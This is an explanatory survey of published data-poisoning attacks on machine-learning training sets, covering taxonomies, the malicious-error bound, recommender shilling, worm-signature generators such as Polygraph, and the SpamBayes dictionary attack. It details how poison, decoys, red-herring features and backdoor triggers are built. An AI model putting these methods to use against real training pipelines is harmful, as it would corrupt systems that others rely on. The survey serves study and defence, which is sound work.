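# Published attacks on machine-learning training sets: the early demonstrations, and how to find and compare the papers

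## What a training-set attack is and what a demonstration must report

A training-set attack is a change to a machine-learning model's training data, made so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Most researchers call it data poisoning. Published attacks have targeted worm detectors, spam filters, image classifiers and language models. The papers' methods and vocabulary differ so much that a reader needs some common definitions before comparing any two of them.

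Most of the published attacks concern supervised learning. A developer collects examples, say emails, and attaches a label to each one, which is the answer the model ought to give: spam or legitimate. A loss function turns each wrong answer into a number, with zero for a correct one. Training then searches a family of candidate functions for the one with the smallest total loss over all the examples. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write this as

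$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in F} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in S} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $S$ is the training set, $x_i$ an example, $y_i$ its label, $F$ the family of candidates and $\ell$ the loss.

The formula has no term for where an example came from, so an attacker's message counts as much as a legitimate one, and the best-fitting function shifts to fit it. Developers take a low training loss as a sign of good performance later because they assume that future data will resemble the training data, which is called stationarity. Anyone who can add to the training set can make that assumption false.

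Barreno and colleagues worked out how much influence an attacker gets in one very simple case. Their detector averages its training points, draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average, and flags anything outside the sphere as an anomaly. It then retrains on whatever it has accepted. An attacker who wants it to accept some distant point places a new point on the edge of the sphere, in the direction of the goal. If the detector started with $N$ honest points, this drags the average by $1/(N+1)$ of a radius. The next point goes on the new edge and drags it by $1/(N+2)$, and so on. Adding up these shrinking steps gives a minimum number of points $M$ for moving the sphere by $D$ radii:

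$$M \geq N(e^D - 1)$$

If the detector starts with 1,000 honest points, the attacker needs about 1,720 points to shift it by one radius and about 6,390 to shift it by two. That is a lot for an attacker who knows everything about the detector and faces no further honest data. Many later demonstrations are interesting because their attackers supplied 1% of the data or less.

Attacks on a finished model are a separate subject. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters only the model's input, as when a spammer misspells the words that a filter blocks. Image researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. By contrast, the attacker in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cannot alter the test image and can change the model's answer only through the training set. The test is whether the victim has to train on something after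 the attacker has acted. For example, if a chatbot only reads a hostile web page while answering a question, nobody has attacked its training set.

### The three axes

In 2006 Barreno and colleagues proposed sorting attacks on learning systems along three axes, and much of the later vocabulary descends from theirs.

The first axis is influence. A causative attack alters training through control over the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes or exploits the finished model. Every training-set attack is therefore causative. The second axis is the security violation. Integrity attacks get harmful input accepted as harmless, while availability attacks make the system unusable. The third axis is specificity, which in this taxonomy is a continuous spectrum from targeted attacks, aimed at one point or a small set of points, to indiscriminate attacks, where any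 of a broad class of errors will do.

The definition of an availability attack has changed. In 2006 it meant an attack that caused so many false positives and false negatives that the system became useless. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) ties it to denial of service, "usually via false positives", which for a spam filter means blocking good mail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) gives the older definition in its list and the newer one in the paragraph beneath it. It also adds a third violation, privacy, in which attackers extract confidential information from the learner.

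### One spam filter, three attacks

The three original axes have two positions each, which makes eight classes, four of them causative. Most later papers use a shorter division into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks. To illustrate all three, suppose an office spam filter retrains every week on 10,000 messages, 100 of them from an attacker. The poison count is 100 and the poison fraction is 1% of messages. The filter scores each message by its words and ignores their order.

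In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker wants the filter to make more errors in general. The attacker fills the 100 messages with everyday office vocabulary. Staff correctly label these messages as spam in the training mail, so the filter learns to treat everyday words as signs of spam and starts to block legitimate mail of every sort. Barreno and colleagues suggest that an attacker might want this because a user who loses enough good mail will probably switch the filter off and then see the spammer's advertisements.

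A targeted attack is aimed at particular inputs and adds no trigger to them. Suppose a rival firm is due to email a bid on Friday. The attacker guesses some of the words in the bid and puts them into the 100 messages, so that the filter blocks the bid while other mail arrives as usual. Barreno and colleagues ran attacks of both these kinds on SpamBayes, a popular statistical filter. A targeted attack can also let one piece of spam in. In their hypothetical example, a watch seller plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends harmless mail saying "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that ignores word order treats the two messages as identical.

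A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a feature chosen by the attacker. Here the attacker gets messages with some rare feature into the training set under the label "legitimate", and the filter learns to pass any message that has it. Ordinary spam still goes to the junk folder. Later the attacker adds the feature to any spam they want delivered. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, explains geometrically that a targeted attack concerns a single point, while a backdoor gives the attacker a whole region of input space. But a backdoor requires the attacker to act twice, first on the training data and then on the input.

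Papers use the term "targeted attack" loosely. It is not unusual to call a backdoor a targeted attack, as Khan and Abusager (2026) do in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. It is safer to check whether the test inputs carry a trigger than to rely on the term.

### What the attacker can change and knows

A threat model is a paper's set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can change. What the attacker can change varies widely between papers. Label flipping changes only the labels of training examples. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the examples, often too slightly for a person to notice, and every label remains one that a human checker would accept. The first backdoor attacks on image classifiers changed both the examples and the labels. Other attackers can only add new items, which somebody else labels.

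That last restriction affects which attacks work against the office filter. Barreno and colleagues assumed that all of the attacker's mail would be labeled spam in the training set, and noted that integrity attacks are easier if the attacker can also add messages labeled legitimate. The indiscriminate attack above works under their assumption, but the backdoor does not.

Attackers also differ in their access to the data. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, separate outsiders who leave altered material on the web for a collector to find from those who send it directly to a system that learns from its users. Some experiments add poison to the training set, while others replace honest items with it, which changes the poisoned fraction. Replacing 10,000 of 50,000 images poisons 20% of the training set, while adding 10,000 to the same 50,000 poisons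 16.7% and keeps all the honest data. When the poisoned fraction is 1%, the difference hardly matters.

A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model and the way it learns. A black-box attacker knows little or none of this, and a gray-box attacker falls anywhere in between. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, adds that authors often don't state whether the attacker knows in advance which test inputs the model should get wrong. Some attacks depend on knowing this.

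White-box assumptions are common, and researchers defend them as a worst case. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a 2012 paper by Biggio and colleagues, assumes that the attacker knows the victim's training data, but concedes that this is generally unrealistic. (A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin between them.) The paper suggests that an attacker could instead use surrogate data drawn from the same distribution as the victim's. But Xu and colleagues warn that performance drops severely when attacks are built on surrogate models. A white-box success rate is therefore good evidence that a weakness exists, but a rather poor guide to how often a real outsider could exploit it.

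### The NIST vocabulary

The closest thing to a standard terminology is now in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the voluntary guidelines on attacks against AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST first published the guidelines in January 2024 and released the finished edition in March 2025. They classify attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge. Their terms correspond roughly to the older axes as follows.

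| Barreno and colleagues, 2006 and 2010 | Vassilev and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Causative | Training-time attack: data poisoning, or model poisoning if the attacker controls the model's parameters |
| Exploratory | Deployment-time attack, such as evasion |
| Integrity: harmful input passes as harmless | Integrity violation: the output serves the attacker's objective |
| Availability: too many errors to be usable (2006); usually false positives (2010) | Availability breakdown: users lose timely and reliable access |
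| No equivalent | Privacy compromise; for generative AI, also misuse enablement (getting around the owner's restrictions) |
| Causative and indiscriminate | Mostly availability poisoning |
| Causative and targeted | Targeted poisoning, as an integrity violation |
| No separate class | Backdoor poisoning |

The main difference between NIST's scheme and Barreno's is that NIST no longer treats specificity as an independent axis. For predictive models, NIST puts indiscriminate poisoning under availability, and targeted and backdoor poisoning under integrity. The rival's blocked bid is a targeted availability attack in the Barreno scheme, because the filter rejects good mail, but in NIST's it is targeted poisoning and so a violation of integrity. Both classifications are valid, but a count of "integrity attacks" in the literature would differ between the two schemes.

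NIST also replaces the division between causative and exploratory attacks with a list of capabilities, including control of training data, control of test data, and a "label limit", which means the attacker does not control the labels. The list is an improvement because it covers backdoors, which need control of both training and test data. It also identifies clean-label attacks as a realistic case. In malware detection, for instance, an attacker can submit files to a shared threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods determine the labels.

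### What to look for in a paper

A reader needs seven things from any demonstration:

- the dataset and its size
- the learner, and whether it trained from scratch or started from a pretrained model
- the poison count and the poison fraction, with the unit (messages, labels, images, documents or tokens)
- what the attacker knew and could change
- the rule for counting a success
- clean accuracy, meaning the poisoned model's accuracy on ordinary test data, beside the same figure for an unpoisoned model
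- what happens if the same number of training items is corrupted at random

Xu and colleagues report most of this in a page or two. Their main dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and their learner is ResNet-18, a standard neural network for images, trained from scratch. The attacker has white-box knowledge and replaces 500 of the training images, or 1%, with imperceptibly altered versions that keep the original labels. An attack succeeds only if the model gives the target image the wrong label that the attacker chose, which is a stricter rule than counting any error.

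The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended output appears, and it depends heavily on which targets are chosen. Xu and colleagues took 100 test photographs of aeroplanes, aimed each at all nine wrong classes, and ran each of the 900 attacks eight times. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked every time and 17.44% worked less than 40% of the time. Images that models trained on clean data classified steadily and correctly throughout training were much harder to poison. For some target classes, the success rate on these images fell to 47.28%, against 93.83% for images on which clean models wavered. Reporting only the average over randomly chosen targets hides these differences, and choosing easy targets can inflate the rate.

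A model can keep its clean accuracy after a successful attack. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) measures poisoning by the fall in accuracy, or in precision and recall, relative to a similar unpoisoned model. This suits indiscriminate attacks but would miss most successful targeted and backdoor attacks because, as *SAGE* explains, a targeted attack affects only one input and ordinary test data does not contain a backdoor's trigger.

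Khan and Abusager show that a model's accuracy on clean images can fail to reveal a backdoor. They trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested them on 2,000 more. With a backdoor in 5% of the training images (400 of them), the clean accuracy of logistic regression, a basic linear classifier, rose from 90.05% to 90.10%, a difference of one test image. Yet the poisoned model gave the attacker's label to 98.56% of the images that carried the trigger. A backdoor paper therefore has to report both figures, and preferably also how often an unpoisoned model gives the attacker's label to the same triggered images.

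The same experiment also provides a baseline of random corruption. Khan and Abusager present their label flipping as an attack, but they chose both the images and the wrong labels at random. On MNIST, flipping 20% of labels lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 7.05 percentage points and that of a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, by only 0.75. If optimised flips did the same damage in the same setting, the optimisation would have achieved nothing. Repeated runs are necessary here as well. Khan and Abusager used a single random seed, and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, their linear SVM lost 6.60 points with 10% of labels flipped and only 6.00 points with 20%. That difference amounts to 12 test images and probably doesn't mean that more corruption helps an SVM.

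Papers about defences should also report how much of the training data the defence removed, because deleting most of a dataset will usually remove the poison too. *SAGE* reports this alongside attack success.

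## Learning theory, recommender systems and worm detectors, 1985–2006

Research on hostile training data began in learning theory. In 1984 Leslie Valiant defined what it means for an algorithm to learn a rule from examples, in a model now known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. His *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (1985) extended the model to examples that contain errors. The standard treatment is Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1988, journal version 1993).

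Kearns and Li assumed a malicious adversary because real errors can take any form, and they wanted guarantees that would hold for all of them. Security was not their main concern, and their examples of bad data are an occasionally faulty teacher and unreliable communication equipment.

### The malicious-error bound

In the PAC model, an unknown rule labels each object positive or negative, and a learner receives randomly drawn examples with their labels. The learner succeeds if, with high probability, it finds a rule whose error rate on new examples is below a target $\varepsilon$. It must do this for any true rule and any distribution of examples.

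In Kearns and Li's model, each time the learner draws an example, it gets an uncorrupted one with probability $1-\beta$ and one the adversary chooses freely with probability $\beta$. The adversary knows the true rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. So $\beta$ is the expected fraction of examples that are poisoned, and the attacker is fully white-box.

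No learner can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ once

$$\beta \geq \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

and collecting more data doesn't help. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* describes this as well known for every nontrivial class of rules.

Suppose that two candidate rules give opposite labels to one kind of object, which makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the honest examples, and agree on everything else. The learner sees honest examples of this kind, with the true label, at a rate of $(1-\beta)\varepsilon$. The adversary, which supplies examples at a rate of $\beta$, makes them all the same kind of object with the opposite label. If $\beta = (1-\beta)\varepsilon$, or equivalently $\beta = \varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, the learner sees both labels equally often on these objects. The data then looks the same whichever rule is true, so the learner can only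 guess, and a wrong guess gives it an error of $\varepsilon$.

For a target error of 10%, the limit is 9.1%. If 1,000 of 1,100 examples are honest and 100 of those are of the disputed kind, an adversary who controls the other 100 examples can exactly cancel the disputed ones. For a target error of 1%, the limit is 0.99%. In the previous section's office spam filter, 100 of the 10,000 messages, or 1%, came from an attacker. That is just over the limit, so in the worst case no training algorithm could guarantee 99% accuracy.

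The learner also needs more examples as the noise rate approaches the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning* shows that if the noise rate is $\Delta$ below the limit, the learner needs on the order of $\varepsilon/\Delta^2 + d/\Delta$ examples, where $d$ (the VC dimension) measures how rich the class of rules is. Halving $\Delta$ quadruples the first term.

The adversary does so much damage because it puts all the bad examples among the disputed objects. If 9.1% of labels were wrong at random, only about nine of the 100 disputed objects would have the wrong label, and a majority vote would still find the right rule. Kearns and Li contrast their model with one by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, in which errors only flip labels at random and efficient algorithms can tolerate large error rates. Valiant had suspected that with malicious errors learning is "only feasible with very low error rates", and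 Kearns and Li partly confirmed this. But they also found classes of rules for which fast, simple algorithms tolerate the highest error rate that any algorithm could.

The bound is of little practical use to an attacker. It shows that the learner must fail for some rule and some distribution, but in practice the attacker chooses neither. It also doesn't show how to construct the poison for a particular dataset. Because the bound applies to the best possible learner, an ordinary spam filter might fail at a far lower poison fraction. The bound also concerns overall error, and a targeted attack or a backdoor can succeed while barely raising it.

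Models of corrupted training data also differ in whether the adversary can choose which examples to corrupt. In the malicious-error model, those examples are selected at random, whereas in the stronger nasty-noise model the adversary selects them and can therefore destroy the most informative honest examples. The difference is roughly that between adding poison to a dataset and replacing items in it. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two models for efficient algorithms and finds that the answer depends strongly on whether the learner must cope with every distribution of examples or only one fixed distribution.

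### Fake profiles in recommender systems

Recommender systems gave people a commercial motive to corrupt training data. A typical system uses the ratings of customers with similar tastes to predict how much someone will like a film. Anyone can open an account and rate films, so a distributor can open many accounts and give its own films high ratings, which researchers call shilling. Michael O'Mahony and colleagues in Dublin were among the first to analyse it, and Shyong Lam and John Riedl tested it on a large set of film ratings in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004).

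Each fake profile in these studies gives the target film the highest possible rating, or the lowest if the aim is to lower its predicted rating. It also rates many other films close to their average, so that the system treats the fake user as a neighbour of many real ones. The usual measure of success is the prediction shift, the change in the target's predicted rating. Suppose a system averages the ratings of a customer's 20 nearest neighbours, who give a film three stars on average. If fake profiles that give it five stars replace five of those neighbours, the prediction rises from 3.0 to 3.5. The number of profiles needed depends on how easily fakes become neighbours, and Lam and Riedl found that systems which compare items were harder to manipulate than systems which compare users. They also distinguished predictions from recommendations, because an extra half star matters little to a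 seller if the film still doesn't reach the short list that customers see.

### Polygraph

A worm is a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer through a flaw in server software. Network filters stop worms by searching traffic for signatures, which are byte patterns typical of a particular worm. In the early 2000s security experts wrote the signatures by hand, usually hours or days after a worm appeared, and researchers wanted to learn them automatically. Polymorphic worms made this difficult because they encrypt themselves differently for every victim, so no two copies look alike.

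Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Polygraph*, a 2005 paper, pointed out that some parts of a worm can't vary, because the exploit won't work without them. These invariants include protocol keywords and part of the memory address to which the worm redirects the server. Polygraph, their system, learns them from two pools of network connections, or flows. A fallible detector called the flow classifier puts each flow in a suspicious pool or an innocuous pool. Polygraph then looks for tokens, byte strings that recur in the suspicious pool, and builds three types of signature from them:

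- A conjunction signature matches any flow that contains all of its tokens.
- A token-subsequence signature also requires the tokens to be in the right order.
- A Bayes signature gives each token a score, based on how much more common it is in suspicious flows than in innocuous ones, and matches a flow if the scores add up to more than a threshold.

In a test with an exploit against the Apache web server, a token-subsequence signature built from only three worm samples caught every worm and wrongly flagged 0.0008% of innocent flows.

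Since the flow classifier makes mistakes, the suspicious pool also contains innocent flows, which Newsome and colleagues call noise. They tested Polygraph on pools of five worm flows and up to 50 innocent ones. For the first two signature types, Polygraph sorts the pool into clusters of similar flows and learns a signature for each cluster. It found the correct signatures even at 91% noise, although it also produced some bad ones. The Bayes signatures worked until noise passed 80% and then missed every worm, because the researchers had set Polygraph to ignore tokens found in less than 20% of the pool. The 80% limit therefore applies to one signature type at one setting, although later papers quote it as the noise that Polygraph can withstand.

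### Crafted noise

The noise in those tests was ordinary web traffic. A year later, in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues considered a worm that makes its own noise. With each real copy, the worm sends the same host a decoy that resembles the copy but lacks the invariants, so it can't infect anything. Many flow classifiers judge traffic by its source or destination and therefore put both flows in the suspicious pool, so one decoy per copy makes half of the pool noise.

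The decoys exploit the way Polygraph forms clusters. At each step it merges the two clusters whose common signature would match the fewest innocent flows. A worm copy shares only a few short invariants with other copies, but it shares longer random strings with its own decoy, and innocent traffic is even less likely to contain those. Polygraph therefore pairs each copy with its decoy and learns a signature made of random strings that no later copy will have. It can't merge the pairs further because they share only protocol keywords, and a signature made of those would match ordinary traffic.

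Against the Bayes signatures, Perdisci and colleagues put many overlapping fragments of a phrase that occurs in roughly 5% to 20% of ordinary web requests into the decoys. Each fragment earns a modest score, but an innocent request that contains the whole phrase gets the scores of all the fragments added together and can score higher than the worm. In one test, the highest threshold that still caught the worms also flagged 11.74% of the innocent flows, and any higher threshold missed every worm.

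Crafted noise does more damage than random noise because learners are designed to discard coincidences. Random innocent flows have little in common, so Polygraph can leave them unclustered or ignore their rare tokens. An attacker relying on dilution alone would need about five decoys per worm copy to defeat the 20% rule. If the decoys share a pattern that the learner selects over the worm's, one or two per copy may be enough.

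Perdisci and colleagues had no access to the Polygraph software, so they wrote their own version from the published description. They put five worm copies in the suspicious pool with one or two decoys each, and repeated this 45 times with one pair of phrases and 20 times with another. They counted the attack on the first two signature types as successful if no signature matched the worm, and the attack on the Bayes signature as successful if that signature flagged more than 1% of innocent flows while still detecting the worm.

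| Signature type defeated | One decoy per copy (50% noise): first phrases / second phrases | Two decoys per copy (67% noise): first phrases / second phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73.3% / 65% | 88.9% / 95% |
| Token-subsequence | 60.0% / 40% | 73.3% / 90% |
| Bayes | 100% / 90% | 100% / 100% |
| All three in the same run | 44.4% / 20% | 62.2% / 85% |

Perdisci and colleagues conclude, a bit too strongly, that 50% noise could prevent Polygraph from generating useful signatures most of the time. The original Polygraph paper had recommended generating all three types of signature and using whichever worked best, so the last row is the important one. It shows that the attack failed more often than it succeeded at 50% noise. At 67% noise, still well below 80%, the attack succeeded most of the time with both sets of phrases. The pools were also tiny, with five decoys among ten flows at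 50% noise.

Perdisci and colleagues discuss two defences and doubt that either would work well. A defender could filter out flows that contain the telltale fragments, but the attacker has hundreds of phrases to choose from and can keep changing them, and heavy filtering might also remove real worm signatures. The defender could also let each byte of a flow count towards only one token. This stops overlapping fragments from adding up, but an attacker could use several separate phrases instead, probably with less effect. Perdisci and colleagues thought the only real solution was a flow classifier that decoys can't fool.

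### Misleading examples with correct labels

Even a perfect flow classifier would not have protected the learner. In *Paragraph*, also from 2006, Newsome, Karp and Song accept that a defender can keep decoys out by monitoring a server and recording only the flows that exploit it. But the attacker still writes the real worms, so what the paper calls a "delusive" adversary can mislead the learner using only correctly labeled examples.

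The simplest version is the red herring attack, which the Polygraph paper had already anticipated. The worm carries spurious features, byte strings that do nothing except get into the signature. Suppose there are $\alpha$ of them and each copy includes each one with probability $p$. After the learner has seen $s$ copies, a spurious feature is in the conjunction signature only if all $s$ copies happened to have it, so about $\alpha p^s$ of them remain. A new copy matches only if it has every one of these. The share of new worms that the signature misses is therefore

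$$F(s) = 1 - p^{\alpha p^s}$$

With 400 features and $p = 0.995$, about 242 remain in the signature after 100 samples, and the signature misses 70% of new worms. Newsome and colleagues built this attack into a real exploit, using 800 bytes of padding that the exploit needed anyway. The measured miss rates agreed with the formula.

In a more gradual attack, the worm includes all 400 features at first, so the signature requires all of them. When the worm drops one, the signature stops matching it until the learner sees a new sample and updates. The worm then drops another. The learner needs 400 samples to reduce the signature to the true invariants.

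To estimate how many machines a worm could infect during such delays, they modelled one that scans the whole internet at random for a million vulnerable machines, while the learner watches 1,000 addresses. On average, each vulnerable machine has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being hit between one sample and the next. An ordinary polymorphic worm, which the learner can stop after five samples, infects 4,990 machines, or 0.5%. The worm that drops its features one at a time infects 330,000, and the random version infects 305,000 with $p = 0.999$. The model favours the defender, since it assumes that every worm sample is recognised and that updated signatures reach everyone instantly. The infection counts are calculated and were not tested by releasing a worm.

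Bayes signatures resist red herrings because Polygraph sets their threshold using innocent traffic, where the spurious features don't appear. *Paragraph* therefore describes another attack on them, using features that do appear in innocent traffic. Suppose ten features occur together in 5% of ordinary requests, and each worm copy carries a random three of them. Each feature is then six times as common in worms (30%) as in ordinary traffic (5%). The scores are logarithms, so adding them amounts to multiplying these ratios. The worm's three features contribute a factor of $6^3 = 216$, while an ordinary request with all ten gets $6^{10}$, or about 60 million. To score as high as that request, the worm's real invariants would have to contribute a factor of about 280,000. In the Apache test, the decisive invariant occurred in 0.008% of ordinary flows, which gives a factor of only about 12,500.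 The defender has to block the innocent requests or let every worm through, and collecting more samples doesn't help.

Decoys and access to the innocuous pool both make this attack easier. Polygraph's designers had planned to use old traffic for that pool, so that nobody could plant a new worm's invariants in it. But the attacker can choose the spurious features and plant them in the pool long before having a worm.

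Hamsa, a newer signature generator, stops adding tokens once a signature causes few enough false positives, so it picks up fewer spurious tokens. In the setting where Polygraph missed 70% of worms, Hamsa missed 5%. But an attacker who can also add noise to Hamsa's suspicious pool can influence which tokens it chooses and drop them one by one. Newsome and colleagues recommended research on algorithms with a proven limit on the number of mistakes they make while learning, such as Winnow, though they hadn't tested it against these attacks.

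### Making the detector block legitimate traffic

A worm author wants a signature that misses the worm, but other attackers might prefer one that also matches legitimate traffic. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) describes an attacker who gets legitimate requests into the suspicious pool so that the system learns to block them. The defence then causes a denial of service, which is an availability attack in Barreno and colleagues' terms.

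Chung and Mok tried the attack on Autograph, an older system that treats a machine as suspicious if many of its connection attempts fail, and learns signatures from whatever else that machine sends. The targets were requests for three university web pages. To make the attack harder, Chung and Mok first gave Autograph a blacklist of content that could not be used in signatures, taken from these requests and five related ones. The attack got around the blacklist by using fragments that straddled two blacklisted blocks. For every workable combination of settings, at least eight of ten rounds produced one or more harmful signatures. The attack used only two machines, but Chung and Mok ran it offline on recorded traffic, without the real scans and worms that Autograph would normally receive.

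Chung and Mok give two objections to the obvious remedy, which is to test every new signature on a stored sample of normal traffic and reject it if it matches too much. The test takes a lot of memory and time, but these systems are meant to react quickly. It also can't protect traffic that doesn't exist yet. Many web addresses contain dates or serial numbers, so an attacker can predict the address of a future page and have the system block it in advance. The signature passes the test because it matches nothing in the sample. In follow-up experiments in 2007, Chung and Mok attacked Polygraph and Hamsa, which both use normal traffic, and blocked between 10% and 100% of requests to the websites of CNN, Amazon and Google.

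Chung and Mok blame signature generators that ignore what the bytes do. The one system they judged safe, Vigilante, replays an attack in isolation and identifies which properties of the input let it take control of the program. A harmless request doesn't take control of the program, so it can't become a signature. *Paragraph* also favours this approach, because spurious features don't affect whether an exploit works. But the defender has to run the vulnerable software under close monitoring, which is slow and harder to deploy than a device that watches network traffic. The approach also needs a mechanical test of whether an input is malicious. No such test exists for email, so a spam filter has to rely on what its users mark as spam.

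## Spam filters and network anomaly detectors, 2004–2010

In the early 2000s, programmers began writing spam filters that learn from mail their users have already sorted. Such a filter counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then blocks messages whose words are more typical of spam. People called these filters Bayesian because many of them used Bayes' rule to combine the evidence from different words. Spammers started padding their messages with random or innocent words, and people in the anti-spam industry disagreed about whether this "Bayesian poisoning" did any harm.

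In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Graham-Cumming noted that vendors' answers to this question tended to favor their own products. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold non-Bayesian filters, claimed that poisoning worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian one, claimed that it had little effect. Paul Graham, whose 2002 essay had inspired many Bayesian filters, agreed with Process Software, but he gave a reason. He argued that to outweigh the incriminating words in a spam, a spammer needs words that are unusually common in the recipient's own legitimate mail, such as the names of friends, and has no way of finding out what they are. Graham-Cumming also had a stake in the question because he worked on a Bayesian filter called POPFile, but he reviewed the published tests.

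Part of the trouble was that "poisoning" covered two different attacks. In what Graham-Cumming called a type I attack, the spammer adds words to a message to get that same message past the filter, which is usually just evasion. A type II attack targets the training set. Users mark the padded message as spam, and the filter then starts to block legitimate mail, as in the indiscriminate attack on the office filter.

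Most published tests examined evasion, and their results were mixed. When Graham-Cumming added random words to a spam, only 0.04% of the altered copies got through. Greg Wittel and Felix Wu got spam past SpamBayes by adding 50 common English words, but the same trick failed against another filter, CRM-114. Critics objected that Wittel and Wu's test messages had hardly any of the header information that filters rely on.

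The main evidence on type II attacks came from a 2004 report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd at Dalhousie University. They added common English words to the spam in a filter's training and test mail and measured precision, the percentage of blocked messages that are spam. It fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Because the test spam was padded too, the experiment mixes the two kinds of attack. But Graham-Cumming found in the data that the poisoned filter was biased towards classifying messages as spam, as expected from a type II attack.

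Graham-Cumming then tried his own attack on a test filter that estimated a word's spam probability by dividing the number of spam messages containing the word by the total number of spam messages. The filter retrained on every message, using its own classification as the label. He flooded it with spam whose body was a single made-up eight-letter word. Each of these messages increased the total without increasing the count for any real spam word, so the estimated spam probability of every real spam word fell. The filter's detection rate dropped from 99.80% to just under 97%. But it took 341,700 one-word messages to get 101 real spams delivered, and the one-word messages made up 97% of all the mail in the test. Graham-Cumming concluded that Bayesian poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

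### How SpamBayes scores a message

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) overturned the second half of that verdict about two years later. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, they attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads, and made it useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. Newsome and colleagues had suggested a similar attack in their work on worm detectors but hadn't tried it on a spam filter.

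The threat model makes fairly modest assumptions. An organisation retrains SpamBayes periodically, say every week, on everyone's incoming mail. The attacker can send it messages with any body text but has little control over the headers. The organisation always labels those messages as spam. The attacker needs no extra effort to meet this last condition, because the messages really are spam.

SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a raw score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam):

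$$P_S(w) = \frac{p}{p+q}$$

Here $p$ is the share of training spam that contains the word, and $q$ is the share of legitimate training mail that contains it.

Take a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word that occurs in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. Then $p$ is 0.1% and $q$ is 1%, so the raw score is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, and the word counts as good evidence that a message is legitimate. Now the attacker sends 101 messages that contain it. There are 5,101 spam messages, 106 of them with the word. This raises $p$ to about 2.08%, while $q$ stays at 1%, and

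$$P_S(w) = \frac{2.08}{2.08 + 1} \approx 0.68$$

The word is now evidence of spam, although nothing about its use in legitimate mail has changed.

The attack raises the spam scores of rare words the most. A word that occurred in one legitimate message and no spam goes from 0 to 0.99, while a common word found in 2,500 legitimate messages and 500 spam messages goes only from 0.17 to 0.19. The attack therefore works mainly through names, jargon and slang, the personal vocabulary that Graham had thought would protect the filter.

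SpamBayes next adjusts the raw score for words it has seldom seen:

$$f(w) = \frac{s}{s+N(w)}\,x + \frac{N(w)}{s+N(w)}\,P_S(w)$$

where $N(w)$ is the number of training messages that contain the word, $x$ is a default score and $s$ sets how much weight the default gets. This gives little protection, because the attack messages themselves raise $N(w)$ and so make the filter more confident in the false score.

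SpamBayes scores a message using up to 150 of its words, choosing those whose own scores are furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It applies a statistical test devised by Ronald Fisher to these word scores twice, once to measure the evidence for spam and once for legitimate mail, and merges the two results into a message score. By default, it labels a message legitimate if the score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" if it is in between. Messages with strong evidence on both sides get the "unsure" label. Nelson and colleagues regard an "unsure" label on legitimate mail as nearly as bad as a "spam" label, since the user has to search through another folder or sort the mail by hand.

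### The dictionary attack

Under this scoring rule, putting a word into an attack message raises that word's score without raising any other's, and a message's score never falls when one of its words gets a higher score. Adding more words therefore never hurts the attacker. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail would ideally include every word, but since that is impossible, a dictionary is a close substitute.

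Nelson and colleagues tried two dictionaries: the 98,568-word list from the spelling checker Aspell, and the 90,000 most common words in a collection of postings to Usenet, an online discussion network. The lists shared about 61,000 words, but the Usenet list also included slang and common misspellings. The mail came from the TREC 2005 spam corpus, which contains 39,399 legitimate messages and 52,790 spam messages. The corpus is based on emails from the energy company Enron that became public after investigators subpoenaed them.

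The filter trained on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. Adding 101 Usenet attack messages, or 1% of the training set, made it misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The Aspell attack did less damage, and a simulated attack containing every possible word did far more. The attacks barely changed how the filter classified spam, so counting missed spam would hardly have revealed them.

It is unclear from the paper's summary whether the 36% includes "unsure" messages. Barreno and colleagues reported the labels separately in 2010, in a test with training sets of about 1,000 messages and the same 1% of poison (about ten emails). After the Usenet attack, SpamBayes labeled 24% of legitimate mail as spam and 29% as unsure. Ten emails could have the same effect as a hundred in a training set ten times larger because the word score depends only on proportions. Barreno likewise found in his 2008 dissertation,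 *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, that the size of the training set made little difference.

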